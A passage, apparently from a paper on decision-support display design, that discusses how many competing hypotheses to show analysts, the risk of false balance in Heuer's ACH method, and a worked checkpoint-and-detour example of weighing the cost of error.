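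The experiments above did not compare strong alternative hypotheses with weak ones, so it is unclear how often people would be misled in this way. A sensible precaution is to require the display to include the alternative that best fits the evidence, and to have someone other than the tool's designer check that it does. Heuer's advice to consult people with different perspectives serves the same purpose.

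Showing too many rivals has the opposite danger. If a bridge has a 97% chance of being open, three columns of equal width could make a clear case look undecided. Evidence that is compatible with three or more hypotheses can also make each of them seem likelier than it is. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* notes that people's probabilities can then add up to more than 100%, and that ACH has no check for this. Software could easily add such a check. The slight rise in wrongly rejected AI advice that Le and colleagues found may be another sign of false balance, though it could have other causes.

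The consequences of being wrong can help designers decide whether an alternative hypothesis needs space on the screen. Suppose that lorries could pass a checkpoint without delay, and that a detour again adds six hours and a drone flight takes one. With a 25% chance of a checkpoint, the commander should plan a detour if no flight is possible, but a flight would save an average of 0.25 × 6 = 1.5 hours, more than the hour it takes. The display should therefore show the checkpoint beside the broken roadway. If a later photograph reduced the chance of a checkpoint to 5%, the flight would save an average of only 0.3 hours, and the display could move the checkpoint to a line that opens on request.
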